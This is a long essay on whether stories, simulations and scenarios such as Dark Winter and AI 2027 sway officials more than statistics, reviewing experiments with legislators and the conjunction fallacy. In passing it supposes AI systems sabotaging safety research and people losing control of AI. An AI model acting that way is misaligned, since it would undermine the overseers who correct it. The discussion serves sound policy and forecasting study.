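In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016).

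The directive is public, but it does not mention the film, and the evidence linking the two comes from people's memories of the meeting. Those memories may be accurate, but officials had worried about computer break-ins since the 1960s, and the film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, the RAND engineer who had warned about them. Reagan's question seems to have brought an old concern to people senior enough to act on it.

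Reagan had asked about hackers, but his question did not determine how the government would respond. The answer came from the National Security Agency, which specialises in codes and eavesdropping and had its own interests. The directive gave the agency wide authority over the security of government computers, including some that held no secrets. Many in Congress disliked that, and in 1987 Congress passed a law returning responsibility for ordinary civilian systems to a civilian agency.

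Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a lone terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. In 1998, *New York Times* reporters, including Judith Miller, wrote that it had disturbed President Bill Clinton enough for him to ask experts whether the plot was credible. That April he met a group of scientists at the White House, and in May he announced new measures against biological terrorism, including stockpiles of medicines and vaccines.

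The speech and the policy are documented, but the evidence for the novel's influence is what people around Clinton told reporters. Clinton also had plenty of other reasons to act. Followers of the Aum Shinrikyo cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had tried to use anthrax, and Henderson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had been warning Washington about disease as a weapon. Rose describes a series of hearings, high-level meetings and executive orders during the decade. Clinton could well have signed the same orders without reading the novel, though perhaps later or with less enthusiasm.

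Clinton's measures led to the national stockpile, which by October 2001 had 50 tons of medical supplies at each of eight sites. His administration also signed the contract that the Bush administration then enlarged. So when Libby played the Dark Winter video, Cheney could ask for more of something the government was already buying.

### Three exercises before COVID-19

Simulated epidemics became common after Dark Winter. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported on Atlantic Storm, an exercise about smallpox spreading internationally, and listed several other alarming war games from the previous three years. Most of these simulations had little visible effect on policy. Three held shortly before COVID-19 have received more attention since, because the pandemic exposed many of the same gaps.

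The Johns Hopkins centre ran Clade X in Washington in May 2018. Former officials again played the president's advisers, this time responding to an engineered respiratory virus with no vaccine. In the scenario, 150 million people died worldwide within 20 months. The centre wanted the United States to be able to produce vaccines against new diseases in months instead of years.

From January to August 2019 the health department ran Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies and a dozen states. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza from China to Chicago, and it made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. The department's draft report, dated October 2019, found that there was too little money, that it was unclear which agency was in charge, and that states struggled to get protective equipment, which the country could not make fast enough. The public learned of the report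 in March 2020, when the *New York Times* published its findings.

Event 201 followed in New York on 18 October 2019. Johns Hopkins organised it with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, and its imaginary disease was a new coronavirus that killed 65 million people in 18 months. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December. The resemblance led some people to claim that the organisers had known about the real virus, and in January 2020 the organisers had to explain that the exercise was not a prediction.

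Only Clade X left the government much time to act before COVID-19. Event 201 took place about ten weeks before the Wuhan report, too late to build a factory or replenish a national stock of masks, and Crimson Contagion had finished only months earlier. But officials had already heard much of what they were told in the exercises. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* traces warnings about the supply of protective equipment to reviews of the 2009 influenza outbreak. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014, the White House set up an office for pandemics within the National Security Council. In May 2018, the month of Clade X, the Trump administration merged it into another part of the council's staff. Defenders of the merger said the work continued, while critics said nobody senior was left in charge of it.

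Dark Winter's players faced a vaccine shortage, overwhelmed hospitals, and disputes between Washington and the states. The government dealt with the vaccine shortage within a year or so but left the other two problems largely as they were, and officials met both again in Crimson Contagion and then in 2020.

### Why some warnings led to action

That uneven result is the most useful evidence here, because the same exercise, with the same players and followed by the same real attacks, produced both action and neglect. The government could buy vaccine. A manufacturer already had a contract, and Thompson could negotiate a larger one without asking hospitals, governors or voters to change their behaviour. Spare hospital beds cost money every year, and most hospitals in the United States are private. Larsen said in 2001 that hospitals were running at about 95% of capacity and that the country had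 chosen private health care, which gave them little reason to keep more beds than they filled. Settling the powers of the states would have meant a political fight.

The vaccination programme failed at a similar point. Cheney and Bush could order the vaccine, but they needed half a million people to agree to be vaccinated against a risk that officials would not describe. Reagan could sign his directive without anyone's agreement, but he could not keep it once Congress objected. An official alarmed by an AI exercise also has to work out what she can do on her own authority.

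Someone inside the government also has to take up the story. Libby showed Cheney the video, Henderson moved from the Johns Hopkins centre to advising the health secretary, and Vessey found an answer for Reagan. Someone in the health department was officially responsible for Crimson Contagion, but its warnings stayed in a draft report, and no one with Cheney's power is known to have pressed them on the president.

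Simulations have much more influence on governments when a real emergency follows. Without the attacks of September 2001, Dark Winter would probably be as little known as Operation Topoff. But an emergency does not guarantee lasting changes, as the lessons of the 2009 influenza outbreak and of Ebola faded. After an emergency, governments can also spend money on the last threat or the most vivid one. Britain's detailed plans for influenza fitted a coronavirus badly in 2020.

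People remember these few cases because of later events, such as the anthrax attacks after Dark Winter and the coronavirus pandemic after Event 201. Nobody has counted the exercises that officials sensibly ignored because the danger was remote, so the known cases make simulations look more predictive, and governments more negligent, than a complete list would.

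## Do stories move decision-makers more than numbers?

Cheney pressed for vaccine after seeing a video of a smallpox epidemic, but nobody knows what he would have done with a one-page memo giving the odds of an attack. To measure what a story adds, researchers have to randomly give some officials a story and others something else, then compare the groups. Several teams have run such trials with American state legislators and local officials, and one team compared the effects of words and figures on military officers.

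The trials measure different things. An official can notice a message, change a belief because of it, come to support a policy, or take action, and any of these can happen without the next. Vance gave AI 2027 his attention but still thought change would be slow. In the trials, stories were about as good as expert information at getting officials' attention, and members of the public remembered stories for longer than figures. But stories did not win more support from officials, and one story made legislators less willing to promote the policy it described.

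### Clicks and opened emails

Only one of these trials concerned AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of them, in late 2021. Each office received one of six versions at random. The emails contained a story, expert information with fact sheets, or, as a control, only basic background about the think tank. Each type had one version about technological competition and one about ethics. Every email invited the recipient to a webinar for legislators that December.

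The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control emails, the stories raised engagement by 34% and the expert information raised it by 28%, a difference too small to show that either works better. These increases are relative, so if ten in every hundred offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean about thirteen responding.

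*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a later article by the same two researchers, puts the gain from stories at 30% and describes two of them. One was about the arrest of Robert Williams after facial recognition wrongly identified him. The other was about growing competition between the United States and China, which sounds more like a theme than a story with characters and events. Legislators of both parties responded to ethical messages as readily as to economic ones. Offices engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI and in states with well-staffed legislatures.

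This happened a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had an opinion about AI to defend. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how AI policymaking at first looked bipartisan but then divided the parties, so their similar responses in 2021 may not have lasted.

Legislators who click on an email also won't necessarily vote differently. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that emailed 6,509 state legislators about childhood abuse and neglect. One group received national figures, another received figures for their own state, and a third received the state figures along with what the problem cost public services. The open rate for the first email was 22.8% with the cost figures, 18.5% with national figures and 14.8% with state figures alone. But only Democrats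 responded to the cost figures, which did not lead more legislators to click through to the policy brief or ask the researchers for advice.

Even the increase in email openings is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues gave everyone in a state the same version so that coworkers would not compare different ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in models that accounted for this grouping. They also could not tell whether a legislator or an assistant had opened the email. The same uncertainty applies to the AI trial, since its emails went to offices.

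### What people remember the next day

Figures can persuade people at least as well as stories at first, but their effect can then fade. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) describes online experiments in which people guessed whether a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product would be positive. Before guessing, they saw one detailed review, a statistic summarising many reviews, or nothing. Each of the 984 participants in the main experiment faced all three situations, with a different product each time.

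In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the three economists report that statistics immediately moved people's estimates by about 20 percentage points and stories moved them by about 18. A day later, the effect had shrunk to about five points for statistics and about 12 for stories. The published paper puts the decline in effect at 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

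The proposed explanation is how people retrieve memories. A figure is hard to recall because memories of similar figures interfere, whereas a particular review has details that set it apart. If so, stories should lose their advantage when people have encountered many similar ones, and in a further experiment they did. Adding some context to a statistic also made it easier to remember. This suggests using figures shortly before a decision and stories when the decision is further off. A scenario may therefore be more useful to an author who wants a minister to think of AI risk months later than to an adviser briefing the minister on the morning of a vote.

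The experiment is still remote from AI policy. Participants had no stake in the products, and the experiment covered only a day, whereas a year passed between Vance's reading AI 2027 and the administration's change of position on Mythos. But a meta-analysis of 14 studies, cited by Winett and colleagues in the childcare trial described below, found that messages in story form had about the same effect two weeks later as they did at first. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone with a middling opinion past about 6% of other people.

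Stories stay with people, which is a drawback if a story turns out to be wrong. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found that false figures had little or no effect on beliefs, while false stories still shifted them substantially. AI 2027 was a forecast rather than a falsehood, and the team behind it has openly revised its dates. Still, a reader who hears that the median is now later may move the story back a few years and keep the rest of it. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan did notice when the dates slipped, and his anger suggests that he had taken them seriously.

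### When a story costs support

Campaigners routinely advise each other to tell legislators a story. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested that advice in late 2019 on three proposals for state spending on childcare. Of the 7,387 state legislators invited to an online survey, 623 gave usable answers. Some read a story about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who could not find good, affordable care for their two young children. Others read the same argument for the policies without the couple, a shortened story followed by the plain argument, or nothing.

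The story did not significantly change support for the policies. Legislators who read it scored 0.27 lower on a seven-point scale than those who had read nothing, a difference that chance could easily produce. But they were less likely to say they would discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff for a briefing. They scored 0.36 lower on that scale, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. They also agreed more with arguments against state childcare, such as that it wastes money. Among Republicans and fiscal conservatives, the story weakened belief in the arguments for it as well.

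Party mattered far more than any message. Republicans' support for the policies was almost three points lower than Democrats', a gap about eight times the size of the story's effect on willingness to promote them. The result is surprising because Winett and colleagues had recently tested the same messages on the general public, and the story increased support among people of both parties.

They suggest several reasons for the difference. Liberal legislators already supported the policies so strongly that their support could hardly increase. Most legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members had to consider their voting records and allies. Legislators also use stories in their own work, so they may be quicker than the public to recognize a story's purpose.

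Legislators may also dismiss a story about one person as an exception. An online experiment with 496 state legislators used stories about food deserts, neighbourhoods where healthy food is hard to buy. Some read about an individual and others about a whole community, with or without a map showing how common food deserts are across the country. Without the map, the individual's story led legislators to think of more objections. Adding the map offset this effect but made no difference to the community's story. The map answers the objection that the case might be rare, which the community's story perhaps did not prompt.

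If that is right, figures and stories serve different purposes, and an author may need both. But in the childcare study, a story combined with a plain argument did no better than the argument alone. That argument was not a map, so the two findings do not contradict each other, but they do not establish how best to combine figures and stories.

Stories similarly had little advantage with local politicians. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (2024) reports a trial in which 331 elected officials each read one of four briefs on how planning rules affect obesity. One was a standard plain-language brief, one used stories to compare the daily lives of people in differently planned neighbourhoods, one presented the risks in simple figures and graphics, and one combined the stories with the risk figures. Officials found all four about equally easy to understand, and about 42% expected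 to use what they had read, whichever brief it was.

Of the officials who read the standard brief, 58.5% thought it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 31.7% of those who read the stories. An official can therefore find a story clear and believable without seeing it as a reason to act. A story set in an unnamed neighbourhood has no local data, which 92% of the officials rated as important in deciding which issues they work on.

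Stories might do better on subjects where people have not yet made up their minds. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had members of the public write stories about their own lives under different policies, with AI agents as co-authors. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and the other, with 894, was about protecting satellites from hackers. For comparison, some people read an expert's short story on the same subject, and others wrote with the AI about something unrelated.

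Writing a personal story changed attitudes to satellite security by 0.54 of a standard deviation more than reading the expert's story did, and by 0.67 more than writing about something unrelated. For science funding the gains were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was not statistically significant. Attitudes to satellites may have moved further because few people have a settled view on them, though the two topics differ in other ways too. That explanation would fit the response to the AI emails of 2021, since the most interested offices were in states that had done nothing about AI. No group in these experiments received figures instead of a story, and the participants were not officials.

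If unfamiliarity makes people open to a story, AI scenarios have probably lost some of their power since 2025. A legislator who has attended hearings on the Hugging Face attack, or put her name to a bill, is more like the legislators who read about Alisha and Jason.

### Giving officials a probability

American national security officials are used to reading about likelihood in words. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not condone percentages for likelihood in its reports, according to a 2015 memo quoted in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017). Intelligence analysts commonly defend avoiding percentages by arguing that numbers make guesses look more rigorous than they are. If so, numbers might embolden decision-makers or stop them from asking for more information.

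Friedman and colleagues tested this worry on 407 officials at two military colleges, mostly American officers of about colonel rank. The officials read invented cases, such as a plan to rescue hostages, and rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported going ahead and how strongly they preferred to wait for more information. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others read that the chance was 65%. Both groups therefore read a story, and only the way it expressed the probabilities differed.

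At one college, 199 officials read a single hostage case. Their support for the raid averaged 5.33 when the probabilities were in words and 4.52 when they were in numbers. Those given numbers were also more inclined to wait. Critics of numbers had predicted the opposite. At the other college, 208 officials read three cases, and their overall support for acting hardly differed between words and numbers. The only clear difference, of 0.92 points, came from the same version of the hostage case. The finding about officials may therefore partly depend on that case, although 1,458 members of the public who took the same survey were more cautious with numbers on average.

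When officials judged how likely statements about world affairs were to be true, those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases, and using percentages hurt the weakest judges most. Training can probably correct this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study with 1,894 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

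The hostage case gives scenario authors a reason to put probabilities in the story itself. AI 2027 put its median dates in a supplement. An official who read "about a 20% chance this year" in the narrative might have reacted more cautiously to the scenes that followed. But the probabilities in the hostage case ran from 50% to 80%, and the question was whether to go ahead with a risky operation. Officials may react differently to a small chance of an enormous disaster, where caution could mean either doing nothing or slowing AI down.

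Officials can also attach too much weight to a number because it is large. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 American local officials, mostly staff, pairs of imaginary programmes and asked which they would recommend, varying fifteen facts about each programme at random. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Using evidence from a randomised experiment instead of a focus group changed the likelihood by about two points, which was not statistically significant. Officials also rated the research behind a large effect as sounder, even when the research itself was the same.

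Large effects also received more than ten points more support when expressed as a percentage change than as a change in percentage points. A risk that rises from 1% to 2% has gone up by one percentage point, or by 100%, so a memo writer can choose the alarming version without saying anything false. Political support for a programme and the ease of fitting it into existing work also counted for more than the quality of the evidence.

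### Extinction as a percentage

The most familiar numbers about AI risk are estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which people in the field call p(doom). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group's median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A separate group's median was 10% for the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because it covers only one way the outcome could happen.

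Well-known figures' personal estimates of the risk from advanced AI range from well under 1% to near certainty, and they often define the event differently. An official cannot derive a policy by averaging these estimates, and even if everyone agreed on a figure, she would still have to decide what to do about the risk.

Some officials have given their own probability of an AI catastrophe. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said about 15% when podcast hosts asked her in late 2023. But it is hard to find an official decision based on such an estimate, and even Kokotajlo, a professional forecaster, relied little on probabilities in his Senate testimony.

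Political leaders have quoted a warning about AI that contained neither a story nor a number. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of other researchers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech in October, shortly before he hosted an international summit on AI safety.

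The statement's influence probably came mostly from its signatures. A leader who repeats the sentence is reporting what the people who build the technology think, and does not have to defend a date, a plot or a percentage. Its vagueness also made it easy to quote. Sunak added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet, so he had accepted the wording without much urgency. His summit cannot be credited to the statement either, because he had met the heads of the same three companies the week before it came out. Nor can the European Commission's AI law, which the Commission had proposed two years earlier.

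### What a fair test would need

None of the officials in these trials read anything like AI 2027.

| Trial | Officials | What they read | Furthest outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | 7,300 state legislative offices | one email | clicks and webinar attendance |
| Purtle and colleagues | 6,509 state legislators | two emails and a one-page brief | requests for advice, social media posts |
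| Winett and colleagues | 623 state legislators | up to about 900 words | stated intention to promote a policy |
| *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* | 331 local elected officials | a short brief | stated likelihood of using it |
| Friedman and colleagues | 407 national security officials | short invented cases | stated support for an operation |

The legislators in the childcare trial who had something to read spent a median of 1.7 minutes on it. A reader of AI 2027 spends hours on it, and may go on to read the supplements and argue about it with colleagues who have also read it. The extra time could strengthen the story's effect or give a sceptic time to find its weak points, and trials of short messages cannot show which.

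Recruiting enough people is the harder problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a researcher needs about 16/d² people in each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. For the typical story effect of 0.15, that is about 700 per group, or 1,400 officials in total. Even if all 535 voting members of the United States Congress took part, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.24 or larger. With 100 senior officials, the minimum would be about 0.57.

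The childcare trial was also too small for the effect it found. Its four groups had roughly 155 legislators each, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.32, but the drop in willingness to promote the policies was about 0.23. The result might be a fluke or exaggerated, so the trial needs repeating before anyone advises campaigners to give up stories.

Researchers can collect more data from a small group of officials by testing each one several times. The political scientist Adam Zelizer did this in a southern state legislature, as described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed about 75 legislators on four each, picked at random. He could then compare the positions legislators took in around 300 cases where they had been briefed on a bill and 900 where they had not. A trial of AI scenarios could do the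 same with a set of AI bills, giving each legislator a scenario for some of them, a probability estimate with reasons for others, and nothing for the rest.

Existing trials suggest that it is difficult to compare stories and numbers fairly. A scenario and a numerical forecast usually differ in their date, their villain and the action they seem to call for, as well as in form. The AI Futures Project has already written a story and a forecast with the same dates, but many officials and their advisers now know AI 2027, so a new pair would work better. Giving some officials a story in which progress levels off, such as the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau", would also be useful. If officials followed whichever story they were given, that would be a reason to worry about scenarios in general.

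The researchers would need to ask officials for their own probability estimates before the reading, soon afterwards and again months later, and then track which questions the officials asked, which bills they sponsored and how they voted. News would reach every group, so an event like the Hugging Face attack would not ruin the comparison unless its effect was large enough to hide that of the reading. Conversation between the groups is a bigger threat, because a legislator who has read a gripping story is likely to tell it to a colleague who was assigned the figures.

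Few cabinet ministers would agree to take part in such experiments, but many rely on staff to read for them, and those staff are more numerous and easier to recruit. A trial could give a hundred advisers the same evidence, as either a story or a forecast, and ask each to write the one-page memo that the minister would see. Judges who did not know which version an adviser had read could then assess how much of the uncertainty in the evidence the memo conveyed.

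## Does detail make a scenario seem likelier than it is?

An adviser who summarises a scenario for a minister has to judge how likely it is, and people tend to base that judgement partly on how coherent the story is. Each cause that an author adds can make the scenario more convincing, because the events follow more naturally from one another. But by the conjunction rule, each addition also makes the whole story less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged.

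*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) uses the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a combination of two things more probable than one of them alone. In its best-known example, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided the mistake. The students who read the description had been judging how well each label fitted it.

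Adding a plausible cause also makes a scenario seem likelier. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students which was more probable, that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable, because it adds a condition to the first, but 58% of the students chose it. In another version, the age belonged to an unrelated man and so didn't help explain the heart attack, and only 29% made the mistake.

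Adding a motive can also make an event seem likelier. Students ranked the likelihood of possible findings about a businessman under police investigation. For one group, the findings included that he had killed an employee. Another group saw the same finding with a motive added, that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, and on average ranked it higher, although the version without a motive covers killings for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and is not the first thing that comes to mind. Good scenario writers look for much the same qualities in a plot.

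### The forecasters in Istanbul

Professional forecasters also made the mistake of rating a detailed scenario as likelier than a simpler one that includes it. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them analysts who worked in forecasting and planning. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters also rated a 30% fall in American oil consumption as less likely (0.22%) than the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices (0.36%).

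No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. The two groups' estimates cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which was wrong. A commenter on *Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay about the experiment, suggested that the mention of Poland might have given forecasters useful information. Poland was under martial law at the time, and forecasters who had not considered that an invasion could cause a break would have had good reason to raise their estimates after reading about one.

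The oil question gives this suggestion some support. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that the effect was smaller there because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. If so, the added cause mattered most when readers had not already thought of it. But this cannot justify the answers of students who saw both statements about the heart attack side by side and chose the wrong one.

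### Imagining an outcome, and imagining too many

Merely picturing an event can make it seem likelier. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory likelier than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll attributes this to people treating an event that comes easily to mind as likely. Imagining a Carter victory gave the students no new facts about the election, so the effect cannot come from learning about an overlooked danger. Imagining an event can also affect behaviour. In a 1982 study by Gregory and colleagues, homeowners who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

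Picturing one future may make it seem likelier than it is. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether picturing several futures corrects this. According to Collins, the study followed experts' predictions for almost 20 years. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes usually forecast better, but Econlib (2006), an economics website, describes his chapter on scenarios as a "fascinating exception".

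Companies hire scenario consultants to make managers less overconfident by having them imagine a wider range of futures. Tetlock ran similar exercises with experts, including one on the future of Canada, in which Quebec might secede. He asked them to break broad possibilities into more specific stories and judge each one. Suppose an expert starts with a 30% chance that Quebec leaves and a 70% chance that it stays. She then pictures three ways it could leave and gives each about a 20% chance. Leaving now has a 60% chance, and unless she lowers her figure for staying, the total is 130%. The probabilities Tetlock's experts gave did add up to more than 100%. The foxes were the most affected because they took each new story seriously, whereas hedgehogs tended to dismiss stories that did not fit their theory.

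The exercise can therefore do the most harm to open-minded officials, the readers a scenario writer would most like to reach. Reading more scenarios will not help them if each one raises an estimate and none lowers another. One remedy is to make the probabilities of all the options add to 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a later forecasting project that taught some participants this rule as part of training in developing scenarios, which took less than an hour a year. The training also told them to question their assumptions and consider best and worst cases. Collins says there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and he calls this training a rare exception. He does not single out the effect of the 100% rule.

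### The case against AI 2027

Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the story of Sable, published *Burdensome Details* 18 years before AI 2027 appeared. He concluded from the Polish example that forecasters should be alarmed by the word "and". He advises readers to take a story apart and ask of each piece, "How do we know this detail?" In his example, a futurist tells a story in which China rejects an arms-control agreement and a war with nanotechnology follows. Yudkowsky asks how the futurist knows that the country will be China. He also warns that evidence for one part of a story does not support the rest, even when one author tells the whole story.

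METR's measurements support AI 2027's claim that AI is getting better at long coding tasks, but they are not evidence for its claims that Chinese spies will steal a model in February 2027 or about how a committee will vote that October. A reader who finds the first claim sound may trust the others more than the evidence justifies. The choice of China as the rival also matters, since *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* records a complaint that readers broadly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China.

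In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus compares the scenario's appeal to the Linda problem and calls the plot a "house of improbable longshots". He supposes that eight things must happen for the scenario to come true, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent "for simplicity". Multiplying gives 0.05⁸, or about four chances in 100 billion, and he concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

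That figure depends almost entirely on the 5%, since eight steps at 80% each would give 17%. Treating the steps as independent also conflicts with Marcus's own argument that if AI agents are not great at research by the end of 2025, every later event is delayed. By the same reasoning, a company that already has excellent AI researchers is more likely to make the next breakthrough. A late step only delays the scenario, and Marcus says he cannot promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years.

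His arithmetic is less convincing than his complaint that the authors do not describe a range of alternative scenarios or say how likely each is.

### Stages that depend on each other

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky also criticises the kind of calculation that Marcus makes. He discusses an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, and an even chance at each would give 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

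The later figures in such a list should change if the candidate gets past the early stages. A candidate who survives three stages that were supposed to stop him is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fourth is better than it looked at the start. People also hesitate to rate a step at 95% or more, even when it deserves it, and multiplying enough of these low estimates makes almost any outcome look very unlikely. Trump's victory does not prove Silver wrong, since 2% events sometimes happen, but the example shows that dividing an outcome into stages can bias an estimate downwards, just as telling it as a story can bias it upwards.

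### What Kokotajlo and others reply

Kokotajlo accepts the point about conjunctions. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a podcast interview, he says that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small", but he expects events to resemble it broadly. To counter the illusion of certainty, he suggests having more branches. His group held a contest for other people's scenarios but received only about 15, mostly of low quality.

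How well one scenario can represent many depends on how many similar scenarios end the same way. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a post by an individual researcher at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, provides a second scenario to compare with AI 2027. The researcher agrees with AI 2027's race ending, and his own most likely timeline puts the loss of human control mostly in 2028. But he rejects much of the plot. He expects several American companies to stay close together, doubts that China will use up its spies to steal a model's weights, and thinks China could be level or ahead by August 2027. He also expects Taiwan to be under at least a blockade by then.

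The outcome therefore does not depend on many of the details, at least in this author's view. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's defence, but the two accounts are not independent. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, used to do safety research at MIRI, and shared assumptions about advanced AI can lead people to the same ending by different routes.

The defence works less well for the dates. Lifland suspects the story has too few shocks, and the MIRI post argues that shocks would mostly cause delay, because a war or strict regulation could slow AI down by more than a breakthrough could speed it up. Tversky and Kahneman describe a related bias, in which people overrate an outcome that requires a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A delay of a year or two in AI has many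 possible causes, each too unlikely on its own to include in the story.

Kokotajlo also replies that writing a scenario shows its authors what they have missed. While his group was working on AI 2027, players in one of its tabletop exercises asked whether very capable AI could build a reliable lie detector. In the game, two rival governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made possible an agreement that neither side would otherwise have trusted. A president could also use the device to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The idea is directly relevant to Vance's worry that China might not pause, although both governments would first have to trust the AI that had designed the machine.

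This is a good reason to write scenarios, and it does not require anyone to believe the result. *AI 2027* makes a larger claim, that writing out a full scenario can show its authors that a possibility is "more or less likely" than they had thought. That may be true, but Carroll's students also changed their estimates after imagining something. Kokotajlo says five people spent more than half a year imagining *AI 2027*. He is in a poor position to tell how much of any change in his views came from new arguments rather than familiarity. His date for AGI did move later during the writing, so at least that estimate did not simply follow the story.

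### Dangers nobody has pictured

People can also underrate a danger because they have never imagined it. In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". They do not examine possibilities that look strange, so those possibilities continue to look strange. The army commander in Hawaii, worried about sabotage, had aircraft parked close together so soldiers could guard them, which made them easier to destroy from the air.

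On this argument, a vivid story can make an estimate more accurate. If an official gives almost no chance to AI systems sabotaging safety research only because she has never thought of it, a story may be the quickest way to make her consider it. Although Tversky and Kahneman warned about scenarios, they also thought them useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

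Pearl Harbor also shows that imagining a danger is not always enough to prepare for it. In March 1941 two senior officers responsible for Hawaii's air defence wrote a report describing a surprise attack by carrier aircraft, probably at dawn, but their commanders were still unprepared. Schelling's foreword also warned against becoming obsessed with a few dangers because they are familiar, whether or not they are likely. A scenario that is widely read in government can make the danger it describes familiar in this way.

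### Telling a correction from an inflated estimate

A scenario corrects a reader's estimate of how likely an outcome is when it includes a route to that outcome that she had not considered and finds credible on outside evidence. If she had already counted that route and the scenario only helps her picture it more clearly, it inflates her estimate. To tell which has happened, she needs to know what she believed before reading.

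Suppose an official estimates a 5% chance that people lose control of AI within ten years. She then reads a scenario in which AI systems sabotage safety research, a possibility she had never considered. After checking the evidence, she thinks this adds 3 percentage points of risk that her first estimate left out, so her new estimate should be 8%. If she says 30%, she should be able to name the evidence for the other 22 points. If she had already considered sabotage and learned nothing new about it, her estimate should stay at 5%.

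Asking people for counts instead of percentages also reduces the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, though it is part of the first. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made that mistake, and only 11% did if they first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

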